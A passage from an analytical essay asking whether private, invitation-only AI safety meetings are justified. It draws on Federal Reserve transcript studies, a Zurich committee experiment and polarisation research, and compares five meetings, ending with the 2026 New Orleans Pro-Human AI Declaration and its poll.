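Still, the series could be worthwhile even if nobody can show that it influenced a law. Some track II participants value the contacts themselves. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, an American visitor to China reports that hallways, meals and private discussions produced "some of the most substantive conversations of the trip". Such contacts might be useful in a crisis, when an official needs to know whom to believe in the other country. That hope is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far, and people who enjoyed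 a meeting are not the best judges of whether it was useful.

### Keeping dangerous details contained

Another argument for privacy is that it stops dangerous knowledge from spreading. Nobody should publish a video of people discussing how to build a pathogen with an AI system's help. Guest and colleagues also worry about leaks to the participants themselves, who might learn how to build a more powerful AI system and take that knowledge home. They fear that this would make institutions reluctant to send people, speed up development before safety research was ready, and give more groups the means to build dangerous systems.

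Making a meeting private does not prevent this, so Guest and colleagues propose that organisers keep such details out of the meeting by asking participants not to share technical specifics, inviting people who will probably comply, and concentrating on conceptual questions. If everyone follows this advice, participants share fewer secrets and there is less reason to keep the meeting private.

The Chatham House Rule is a poor safeguard for dangerous details, because it allows everyone to use what they hear. A group that has to discuss such details needs stricter secrecy and a good reason to trust each guest with them. It could also close only the session where those details come up.

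### Small groups and press coverage

In two hours, ten people can each speak for twelve minutes, while a hundred would have 72 seconds each. A small group has time to find out why its members disagree, but a large one may not. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest that the organisers of a deadlocked meeting give the question to a working group. They again cite Jones, who thinks that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a larger group from the two countries had failed, because submariners share a way of life.

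This argument supports keeping a meeting small but not keeping it private, since ten people could work through a disagreement and then publish a full record of it. Guest and colleagues also want organisers to invite people who will "engage constructively" and are keen to work with others on safety. Choosing people this way may well help a group get past a deadlock, but it can also leave out the strongest dissenters.

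IDAIS shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a group has worked through its disagreements. According to IDAIS, participants in Beijing held technical and policy discussions on the first day and ended that day with a consensus statement, which 24 people signed. They can hardly have resolved deep disagreements in a day. More likely, they had agreed on most of the text beforehand, or someone had already drafted it.

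A defender could also argue that researchers in a young field need to discuss strange or half-formed ideas without seeing them in sensational headlines. The San Juan organisers came close to this argument when they kept the press out in 2015, but they gave candour as the reason, not bad coverage. Guest and colleagues do not make the argument either, but they worry that public attention could hurt the careers of people who attend talks with a rival state, a danger that is more specific and easier to take seriously.

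Paul Berg's experience at Asilomar in 1975 is evidence against closed meetings. He thought that inviting journalists had made the conference's recommendations more legitimate, by preventing it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". Guest and colleagues cite him but think his point usually matters less than the benefits of confidentiality. They are probably right about a small workshop that publishes nothing. Berg's point matters more for a group that, like his, wants the public to accept its recommendations.

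### Naming guests and speaking for a field

None of these arguments automatically justifies keeping the attendee list secret. Guest and colleagues treat secrecy as a separate question and are unsure of the answer. It could lower the political risk to attendees and stop one controversial attendee from damaging everyone else's credibility, but it would also deny attendees credit for working on safety. Their compromise is to name only the attendees who would benefit from publicity and to admit that the list is incomplete, much as the Centre for Effective Altruism could have done in 2019.

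They don't think organisers could, or should, hide the names from governments. A secret list would therefore do little for a scientist who fears her own government, though it could still protect her from hostile newspapers. That protection can matter even when the government approves of the talks, as Pugwash found with the Johnson administration.

Judging by IDAIS, names are often less sensitive than remarks. Its participants included well-known people from two rival states, and dozens of them signed the statements. However, the lists of signatories do not include everyone who attended. Zhang attended the Venice meeting but is not on IDAIS's list of those who signed there, and IDAIS's accounts of Beijing and Shanghai do not name the Chinese officials whom the scientists met.

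The Singapore meetings were more open about who came. Tegmark and colleagues list the participants with their affiliations, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The next version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. Its contributors also include employees of ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei. Both documents state that contributors' views are their own and not necessarily their employers'. So at least some employees of rival companies in rival states are willing to appear on the same public list, although anyone who objected to this may have stayed away.

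Organisers can also publish much of a discussion without attributing it. Tanner and colleagues did this for the private dialogue on AI summits that they described in August 2026. They published the participants' briefing, with the discussion questions, and then an anonymised summary of the answers. Outsiders could see what the group had been asked and where people disagreed, while speakers kept the protection of the Rule.

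A claim to speak for a field needs a different justification. If guests speak freely because they represent only themselves, even a hundred of them together do not represent AI researchers in general. The Singapore documents are open to this objection because they use the word "consensus". In 2025 a committee of eight prepared a draft, which went to all the participants, and revised it over several rounds in response to their comments. Tegmark and colleagues present the result as points of "broad consensus among diverse researchers", but they don't mention a vote in their account of the process. Six of the eight committee members had already signed at least one IDAIS statement or would do so that July, so the two projects are not independent evidence of what scientists think.

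The organisers did give outsiders some say afterwards. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the text a "living document" and invites comments from researchers around the world. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and Singapore AI Safety Hub welcomed ethicists and people who had never read the first version to *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, a workshop on what to change, though the organisers still had to approve each registration. The text is also limited to technical research, unlike the Asilomar principles. A research agenda that about a hundred named people helped to revise is useful, and the Singapore organisers could describe the text as that instead of calling it a global consensus.

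## Whether privacy makes discussion more candid, and candour makes it better

Defenders of closed meetings usually claim both that people say more of what they think when outsiders can't hear them or find out who said it, and that a group reaches a better result when its members speak candidly. The first claim could be true and the second false, for instance if all the guests shared the same mistaken belief. The San Juan organisers implied both when they said they wanted discussions to be "candid and constructive".

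### When a guest will speak up

Suppose a guest is deciding whether to say that her company's safety tests are poor. Let *b* be what she gains by saying it, such as good advice. Let *c* be what it costs her if her employer learns that she said it, and *p* the probability that this happens. She speaks if:

*b* > *p* × *c*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that *b* is 2 and *c* is 20. If *p* is 0.3, her expected loss is 6, so she stays silent. If *p* is 0.05, her expected loss is 1, so she speaks. Her decision changes at *p* = 0.1, where her expected loss equals *b*.

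The Chatham House Rule lowers *p* only if people who hear the remark later can't tell who made it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the remark reaches her employer, who then guesses at random among the guests who could have made it. If ten guests could have made it, *p* is 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05, and she will speak. If she is the only guest who knows about the tests, *p* is 0.5 and her expected loss is 10. She will then stay silent unless the organisers can get the chance of a leak below 10%, which probably requires a stricter rule. This kind of anonymity fails easily, as it did when Scott Garrabrant's listener recognised an unnamed speaker from the subject of a talk.

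Privacy from outsiders also doesn't help a guest who is afraid of someone in the room. If a junior researcher wants to criticise a donor's favourite project and the donor is present, the donor will hear her whatever the confidentiality rule, so *p* is 1.

The model also applies to dishonest remarks. A company representative may want to make a misleading claim that independent specialists would expose if they heard it. A closed meeting lowers the risk of exposure, so privacy can encourage misleading claims as well as honest ones.

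### What Federal Reserve officials stopped saying

Some of the best evidence on whether privacy makes discussion more candid comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Its 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time, normally meet eight times a year. Starting in the 1970s, staff recorded the meetings to help them write minutes. Members thought the staff then erased the tapes, and did not know that typed transcripts survived in an archive.

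Most of them found out in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economists could now test his prediction by comparing the earlier transcripts, from when members did not expect their words to become public (University of Texas at Austin, *How the Fed Makes Decisions*, 2025), with the later ones.

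FOMC members disagreed more in discussion than in their votes, which were public all along. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) used the transcripts to record whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposal. The official dissent rate was 7.5%, but the rate of disagreement in discussions of the short-term interest rate was around 30%. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where judges dissented in 9% of official decisions and 40% of private conference votes.

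Fear of the public may not explain the whole gap. Some members may have changed their minds during the discussion, or thought the Fed should present a united front. Customs also differ between institutions. Members of the Bank of England's equivalent committee dissented in about 17% of their official votes. But the gap is a good reason not to infer from a nearly unanimous public text that nearly all the people behind it agreed.

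*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares the Fed committee's discussions before and after members learned about the transcripts, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal once they knew. This held after controlling for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. An earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reports the same for the committee's discussions of which way rates were likely to move next.

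They also found that the new policy did not affect members' votes, as expected, since the Fed had published those both before and after 1993. Members did become less likely to object to a proposal and then vote for it. That would fit a concern for their reputations, because readers of the transcripts could now see the switch.

Meade and Stasavage concluded that openness had hindered free discussion and may have let Greenspan's views dominate. This is good evidence that privacy makes discussion more candid, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes around the same time. For instance, the economy was recovering from a recession, and President Clinton appointed several academic economists to the Fed's board.

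### Less argument, more preparation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both a cost and a benefit of publicity. The cost, which they call conformity, is that members go along with the group to avoid looking foolish. The benefit, which they call discipline, is that members prepare better because outsiders will judge their contributions.

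They used software to sort the words in the transcripts into 40 topics, and compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after. To keep new appointments from distorting the results, they followed only the 19 members who were serving at the time of the discovery. They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, which they have had weeks to study. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates.

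| Average change per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures and argued less with one another. Greenspan was at least partly right. But some of the drop in the number of statements may be an artefact, because Fed staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

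Hansen and colleagues therefore made a second comparison. Someone new to the Fed still has a reputation to make, so publicity should affect newcomers more than veterans, whereas a recession or a change in editing should affect both in much the same way. They estimated how differently a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years' experience had reacted, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the average before 1993:

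- In the discussion of the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers by 48% more than veterans did. They also raised topics that their colleagues were not discussing.
- In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers cut their statements by 34% more and their questions by 52% more. They kept to fewer topics, and their estimated probability of not dissenting rose by 3.5% relative to veterans.

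So newcomers seem to have prepared harder and then conformed more. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how much other members later talked about the same topics. Relative to veterans, newcomers' influence from one meeting to the next rose by 1% to 6%, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how similarity was measured. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, but did not claim that American monetary policy had improved.

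Both effects are less certain than this suggests. The result on dissent was no longer statistically significant when the analysis used 70 topics instead of 40, and Meade and Stasavage's record of voiced dissent showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. The other effect was checked by repeating the analysis as if the discovery had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers then seemed to rise by almost as much as in 1993, although the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

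The influence measure could also count conformity as influence, because a newcomer who starts to imitate her colleagues will resemble what they say at the next meeting. Conformity doesn't explain the gains within a single meeting so easily, because newcomers gained influence from the first discussion, where they had become less like their colleagues.

Even so, the usual case for closed AI meetings leaves out the discipline that comes from outside scrutiny. A guest who knows that no outsider will read her claims has less reason to check them beforehand. The Bank of England tries to get both candour and discipline. Its committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and reads out prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not transcripts of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve of this arrangement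 because people reading from a script have already done their thinking.

Opening a meeting may also just move the candid discussion elsewhere. Greenspan worried that publication would lead members to hold honest discussions before the official meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably don't explain the results, which became stronger when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out of the analysis. But the visits do show that a published transcript can miss an important part of the discussion.

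### An experiment with a right answer

Neither team of economists could say whether the Fed made better decisions in private, because nobody knows for certain what the right interest rate was. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, avoided this problem by giving 132 students in Zurich a question with a known answer. The students worked in groups of three, with two committee members and an observer:

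1. A computer chose a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability.
2. Each committee member had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant seeing a ball that always matched the jar. Otherwise the member saw a ball that matched it only 55% of the time.
3. The members told each other what they had seen, or declined to, and then chatted for 90 seconds.
4. They voted. The committee chose red only if both members voted for red, and otherwise it chose blue.
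5. The observer estimated how likely it was that each member had been well informed. The members' pay depended entirely on this estimate.

The members therefore wanted to look well informed, and being right helped them only if it impressed the observer. Fehrler and Hughes varied how much the observer could see.

| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
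|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each member's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, the votes and the whole conversation | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When the observer saw only the decision, 92% of members told their partner how well informed they were, and almost all of them told the truth. When the observer could read the conversation, only half told their partner, and 51% of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. A poorly informed member whose partner disagreed with him also had a reason not to change his vote, since a change would suggest he had been guessing. Many members voted for what they had first seen even when their partner probably knew better. The committee then failed to agree on red, and the decision was blue by default.

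This supports both of the defenders' claims, since members who met in private were more honest and made better use of what they knew. But the overall error rate was only about six points lower in private than under full observation, and with standard errors of about three points on each figure, that gap could be chance. The gap for red jars is much too large to be chance. For blue jars, publicity reduced mistakes, because a committee that can't agree on red will rarely abandon blue wrongly. Someone who mainly wants to prevent unjustified changes to the status quo might therefore prefer the committee to meet in public.

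The most surprising result is in the middle row, where the observer saw members' votes but not their conversation. Well-informed members lied about what they had seen 19% of the time, apparently to stand out from their partners, although Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that members would share information just as well in this setting. Organisers who keep a discussion private but publish each guest's vote could create the same temptation. A statement that everyone signs reveals less about individuals.

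The students also had no chance to prepare, so the experiment included the main drawback of publicity, that people try to look good, but not the discipline that Hansen and colleagues found at the Fed.

### Private bargains and public reasons

Political theorists have long debated how an audience changes what people say. Jon Elster compared the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789–91, which met in front of public galleries. He distinguished arguing, in which people try to persuade one another with reasons, from bargaining, in which they make threats and promises.

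An audience makes open self-interest embarrassing. A landowner who wants lower taxes on land has to explain why they would be good for the country, and may have to moderate his demand to fit the explanation. Elster called this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its discussion of secret and open deliberation with it. But Elster also saw that an audience tempts speakers to show off and makes it humiliating to change one's mind. He therefore thought that secrecy encourages bargaining but can also improve any genuine argument that takes place.

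Meade and Stasavage recount that James Madison, a delegate to the 1787 Constitutional Convention, thought full publicity would have made his colleagues more reluctant to give their true opinions, and that secrecy had been critical to the convention's success. The delegates also agreed in private to protect the Atlantic slave trade for twenty years and to count three-fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in Congress, with no enslaved people there to object. Opening the meetings to the public might not have changed this, but people who speak frankly to one another can still make decisions at the expense of those who are absent.

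Simone Chambers, a political theorist, made a similar point in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004). Secrecy can improve the tone of a discussion, because speakers don't have to flatter an audience or defend everything they have said before. But it also lets them rely on reasons that satisfy only the people present. At a private meeting of AI companies, for example, everyone might accept that no company can reasonably delay a release while its rivals carry on. Anyone making that argument in public would also have to convince people who bear the risk and get none of the profit.

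Elster and Chambers explain how privacy could help or harm a discussion, but not how large either effect is. The American and French assemblies also differed in ways other than secrecy, including their size and the political crises around them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether philosophers writing about publicity have paid enough attention to such empirical complications.

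### Candour among people who already agree

The students in Zurich benefited from honesty because they often had different information. A group whose members have read the same things and reached the same conclusion has less to gain from it. It may even do worse because of group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme version of their opinion after discussing it.

In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put residents of Boulder, a liberal city, into small groups with one another, and did the same with residents of Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their own opinions anonymously before and after. The discussions moved people in Boulder further to the left and people in Colorado Springs further to the right,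 and most groups had less internal disagreement than before.

Since the final answers were anonymous, participants were probably not just pretending to agree. One explanation is that in a like-minded group, most of the new arguments members hear support the side they already favour. Even if every speaker is sincere, the group will still hear a one-sided case. More candour won't help unless someone in the group privately disagrees.

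Discussion doesn't always polarise a group. James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which give random samples of the public balanced briefing materials and trained moderators, haven't shown a consistent drift to the extremes. A group can also become more accurate as it becomes more extreme, if its members were right to begin with. But the organisers of a meeting like the 2026 Summit on Existential Security choose guests partly for their shared concerns, so the guests are more like the Boulder groups than a random sample. If they leave more confident than they arrived, that is weak evidence that they have learned anything.

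### How far this applies to AI meetings

None of these researchers observed an AI meeting, and such meetings differ from the Fed in several ways that matter.

The 19 people who take part in FOMC meetings attend because it is their job, whereas an organiser chooses the guests at an AI meeting, who then decide whether to come. Privacy may attract people who would refuse to speak in public, a benefit the Fed studies could not detect. But it can't bring out the views of people who were not invited.

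Commercial interests weaken the comparison further. The economists assumed that Fed members mainly wanted to look competent, and the students had no stake in the colour of the jar. An employee of an AI company may want to look competent too, but her company can also gain or lose a lot of money depending on what officials or rivals believe. A promise not to quote her won't remove any reason she has to keep a test result secret. There is some evidence that people are more open than their interests would suggest. Fehrler and Hughes cite an earlier experiment by Goeree and Yariv, in which committee members who could chat freely shared their information despite a clear incentive to hide it. But that experiment had only laboratory stakes, and an AI company's lawyers may have told its employee what she can't discuss.

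The FOMC also has to set an interest rate, so its members can't leave every disagreement unresolved, as guests at an AI workshop usually can. A candid objection at a workshop may therefore have no effect on the final text, because the drafters can avoid the subject. It is also much harder to tell whether the text is any good, because nobody can yet check most recommendations about superintelligence the way an experimenter can check an answer by opening the jar.

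Privacy probably affects well-known guests differently from junior ones. Hansen and colleagues summarise theoretical work in which experts unsure of their ability conform when watched, while experts sure of it may exaggerate or take contrarian positions to look clever. A public panel might therefore make a new researcher too cautious and a famous one too bold. Privacy could reduce both effects, although the new researcher would still have to worry about any future employers in the room.

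The evidence from AI meetings themselves is anecdotal. The guest who would describe the first Senate forum only anonymously was evidently more comfortable without attribution. But at a workshop whose recordings anyone can watch, Sam Bowman of Anthropic talked about the "scary things" that current models can do. Neither example shows what the same person would have said under a different rule.

An organiser could test both claims with a fairly cheap experiment. At a workshop with many small discussion groups, she could ask all the participants to write down their views on the same question in private. She could then randomly assign half the groups to talk under the Chatham House Rule and tell the other half that she would publish a transcript with names. If privacy produces candour, the private groups should voice more of the views their members had written down. To test whether candour improved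 the discussion, outside specialists could rate each group's recommendations without knowing which rule it had followed.

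## Whether different guests or different rules would answer the objections

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the San Juan and Asilomar meetings, held another closed meeting in New Orleans. It invited a very different set of people and kept the guest list officially private, which it had not done at the earlier two. The meeting is therefore a rough test of what critics object to. It should have drawn much less criticism than the earlier meetings if they object to who gets invited, but at least as much if they object to secrecy.

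### New Orleans, January 2026

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article for The Verge, reports that about 90 political, religious, labour and community figures met in a Marriott hotel. Nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. The guests included supporters of Donald Trump and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The Chatham House Rule applied. The guests who spoke to Nguyen said that Max Tegmark had invited them.

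Nguyen puts the meeting in early January. The event site, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26–28 January, as does the heading of the final text the institute published. The later dates are almost certainly right, since the site also listed when guests should check in.

The guest list was less secret than Nguyen's account suggests, because the event site has biographies of 100 people. A biography doesn't prove that someone came, and Tegmark has none. Twelve of the 100 worked for the institute and six for Worldview Studio, which seems to have handled logistics. The other 82 included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the privacy organisation EPIC, Black in AI Safety and Ethics, the Heritage Foundation, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and several parents' groups that campaign against harm to children. At least nine were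 from organisations that worry about catastrophe, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

The institute left out the large AI companies on purpose. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had ended up dominating other events "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities". The biographies do include the chief executives of two small AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI. They also include donors, with two people from Omidyar Network, which funds work on technology policy, one of whom is its chief executive.

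These choices largely answer the objection about company heads, since Google can't steer a discussion it isn't in. They partly answer the objection about AI ethics, since rights groups had far more places than at Bletchley. Workers were less well represented. Only one of the 100 came from a union body, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, though Nguyen mentions union representatives in the plural. The Global South was the least well represented, as AI Safety Asia appears to be the only organisation on the site that focuses on any part of it.

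### How the declaration came about

The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute published on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. Some of the principles are much more specific than anything agreed at Asilomar. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". They also want criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

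Hardin (2026) writes in the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, that the coalition wrote the declaration in several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans "to ratify it". One of the earlier meetings was probably the trial run in Manhattan that Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, described to Nguyen. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't go to New Orleans but helped draft the declaration after months of conversations between her union and Tegmark. So at least one person who missed the meeting had more say in the text than many who were there.

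The meeting sounds more open-ended in Richardson's account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, asked the participants to identify principles, and the goal was to have a declaration by the end. The two accounts are compatible if the guests revised and approved an existing draft, but it is hard to tell how much they revised. The event site has a version of the text with a preamble that the institute labels as its own draft. Apart from some repeated items, the principles in this version match the published ones almost word for word. If it dates from before the meeting, the guests changed very little, but the institute may have updated the site afterwards.

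According to Richardson, Aguirre opened the meeting with a speech against what he called a "race to replace" humans. The same phrase is in the preamble, which the institute wrote and signed alone. This resembles what people complained about in the reading list at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, but it is milder because everyone could see that the preamble was the institute's work and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

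Nguyen reports that even the least popular position had the approval of 94% of attendees. If 90 people voted, about five withheld their support. Nguyen doesn't identify the position or say how much support a proposal needed to be included, and the institute has not published a list of proposals that failed.

Some subjects came up in the discussion but not in the text. Richardson's summary mentions algorithmic decisions in employment and lending, and a call for stronger protection against surveillance. Both were on the Bletchley critics' list, but neither "discrimination" nor "surveillance" appears in the declaration, which treats privacy as a matter of personal data. Allen recalled quick agreement that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons, but the published principle covers only control of weapons of mass destruction. The drafters may have thought that general principles on human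 control and liberty covered these points. Still, inviting people who work on a problem evidently does not guarantee that the final text will mention it.

After publication, the institute invited "organizations and prominent individuals" to sign. The declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations. They include Bannon, Susan Rice (a former US national security adviser), Yoshua Bengio, and Meredith Whittaker, who had been a guest at Asilomar. Some signatories are not prominent, including a bus driver and a 7th grader. Engineers at Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, so employees of companies that the institute had excluded from the meeting could endorse the declaration but not change it.

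The coalition was broad, but parts of it did not stay together for long. Allen's organisation, Humans First, signed the declaration and held a cross-party event in a New York church hall in March. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives", as the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports. That doesn't mean its members had changed their minds about the principles, since people can agree on a text and still not want to campaign together.

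### What the poll can show

Javorsky saw the obvious weakness in a meeting of activists. She told Nguyen that one can gather civil society groups in a room and think the result is representative, "but you have to actually validate those with real people". The institute therefore commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February, three weeks after the meeting. As the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes it, respondents chose between two visions:

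- Under statement A, AI serves people instead of replacing them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentration of power. Children, relationships and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for harms.
- Under statement B, AI progresses fast with few heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

Statement A won by 80% to 10%. It had the support of 89% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of those who voted for Trump. Respondents also rated individual principles. Agreement ranged from 69% for the prohibition on superintelligence, which only 9% opposed, to 85% for giving humans the authority and capacity to override AI systems. (The press release gives 83% as the highest figure.)

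The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, about what one would expect from 435 people chosen at random. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points, so the larger figure presumably allows for heavy weighting of the answers. The lead of 70 points is far larger than either margin, so the wording matters more. Statement A combines several popular goals. A voter who cared only about children's safety had to choose the same answer as one who wanted strict control of monopolies, and the question, at least as the institute describes it, mentioned no possible drawbacks. If it had mentioned slower medical research, the result might have been closer.

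Even so, the poll is better evidence about people who did not attend than San Juan or Asilomar produced. It also shows that the guests were not typical. The least popular position among the guests had 94% support, more than the 85% of voters who supported the most popular principle. Some of the gap may come from voters who had no opinion, but one would expect a gap if the institute invited people who already cared a great deal about the subject.

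Agreeing with a finished text is different from helping to write it. Voters in the poll, like people who signed online, could respond only to subjects that someone else had picked. Suppose 90% of voters would support a principle that employers must bargain with workers before introducing AI. That would make it more popular than anything the institute tested, but the poll could not have revealed this because nobody asked about it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute made similar demands when it endorsed the declaration. It added a statement calling for broader collective bargaining rights and for workers to have "a hand in shaping when and how" others develop and deploy the technology. The 33 principles contain neither demand.

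This matters by the signatories' own standard, because one of their principles is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life "require democratic support". A favourable poll is one kind of democratic support, but critics who make the democratic argument also want people to help set the agenda.

### Five meetings compared

The table compares New Orleans with four earlier meetings. "Unknown" means that the published accounts discussed so far do not settle the point, and they settle very little about the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced an earlier edition in advance in *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, partly to allow feedback. The organisers called that edition invite-only and did not promise to publish details of every event.

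| | San Juan, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 | Bletchley, 2023 | Existential Security, 2026 | New Orleans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the guests | Host | Host | Host government | Host | Host |
| Guest list published | Names, biographies, photograph | Names, biographies, photograph | Organisations only | Unknown | Officially private, but biographies on the event site |
| Press admitted | No | Unknown | Unknown for the roundtables | Unknown | Unknown, though some guests worked in the media |
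| Remarks attributable | With the speaker's consent | With the speaker's consent; most talks and panels posted | Official summaries without speakers' names | Unknown | No |
| Who drafted the text | Tegmark, Russell and Dewey | Organisers, then guests in groups and surveys | Declaration unknown; government wrote the summaries and discussed them with chairs | Mostly an AI model, for a survey report the organisers checked | Institute (preamble); coalition workshops (principles) |
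| Dissent recorded | None in the letter | Some signatories' comments; no scores or failed proposals | None in the declaration; some guests issued their own statement | Range of survey answers | Lowest approval figure; two signatories' reservations |

The five meetings differed a good deal in how much they disclosed, but the host chose the guests at all of them. San Juan and Asilomar were fairly open about names and still drew most of the objections in this dispute, so secrecy can't be the whole problem. New Orleans brought in different guests but was still open to criticism, because the host decided who counted as a representative of labour, faith or the public.

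New Orleans can also be seen as planning for a political campaign. Weingarten told Nguyen that the declaration was a mission statement for a coalition that would pressure lawmakers, and in February the institute had also launched an advertising campaign for AI rules, costing up to $8 million. Unions and political parties routinely plan campaigns in private, and nobody expects them to invite their opponents, so on this view the institute didn't need a neutral guest list. The objection applies only when organisers go from saying what their coalition wants to saying what everyone wants. The institute came close to that when it described its poll as "a clear mandate for policymakers".

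### Publishing names, money and disagreement

The easiest remedy is to publish who attended and who paid. This wouldn't add anyone to the meeting, so it can't satisfy unions or the Global South on its own. But it lets outsiders check claims on both sides, which can also protect organisers from false criticism. For example, Blue and Hogan wrote that Whittaker had been absent from Asilomar, and the published list showed that they were wrong.

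Some guests have good reasons for privacy. A progressive organiser might lose allies if they learned that she had spent two days with people from *War Room*. Garrabrant's proposal to hide only the names of guests who ask would let her stay anonymous. Hiding funders' names is harder to justify, because a donor to a meeting faces less danger than a dissenting employee and may have more influence. The institute did not name who paid for the New Orleans meeting in its press release or on its event page. Publishing donors' names would show critics whose influence to look for, but it would not remove the suspicion of capture, as Pugwash learned when its dependence on Cyrus Eaton's money became a political problem.

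Organisers could do more good by publishing the guest list before the meeting. Irish unions got a short slot at the Dublin summit after complaining three months ahead, whereas a complaint in November would have got them nothing.

Recording dissent would help most with the objection about agreement among chosen guests. The New Orleans website is a modest advance. Besides the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's statement, it prints a reservation from Project Liberty Institute, which thought the provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive "will need elaboration". But both organisations signed. The reasons of the five or so people who withheld approval from the least popular position might be more interesting, but there is no public record of them.

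A better record would give the vote on every proposal, including the ones that failed, with a short paragraph from the losing side. The Chatham House Rule allows this as long as nobody can identify the dissenters. At Asilomar, such a record would have shown which proposals the 90% threshold excluded. Organisers should probably publish totals instead of each guest's vote, to avoid the temptation to lie that Fehrler and Hughes found.

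A record of dissent includes only disagreement among the people the host invited. The guests at New Orleans came from opposite political parties but, as Nguyen describes them, were all fed up with the technology companies. Agreement between Bannon's allies and Sanders's supporters is more impressive than agreement among eighty AI researchers because shared politics can't explain it, but the guests' shared grievance against the companies can.

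### Letting someone else choose the guests

The simplest way for an organiser to get a more independent guest list is to offer places to groups and let them pick their own delegates. The host of a safety meeting could give three seats to a union federation, which would send people its members trust, instead of inviting a union official the host happened to know. This would have answered much of the British unions' complaint about Bletchley. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation". A guest picked by the government would have been a poor substitute for one the unions had chosen.

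The host still decides which groups get seats. It could limit that power by asking a committee with no stake in the result to allocate the seats, or by letting known critics nominate a fixed share of the guests. The second option would suit a meeting on existential risk, where the host may not know the strongest dissenters or may find them tiresome.

Independent selection would have changed the New Orleans meeting considerably. In the institute's own poll, 10% of voters preferred fast, lightly regulated development. A random group of 90 voters would include about nine such people, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 10,000. At the real meeting, only about five people withheld support from even the least popular position. Inviting more opponents would probably have slowed the discussion and weakened the text, which campaign organisers would have good reason to avoid. For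 a meeting that claims to speak for the public, including them would have been a fairer test of the ideas.

None of these changes would work without money for the people chosen. Without help with travel and visas, independent selection could answer the Global South's objection about invitations but barely change who attends or who has influence.

### Comments before the text is final
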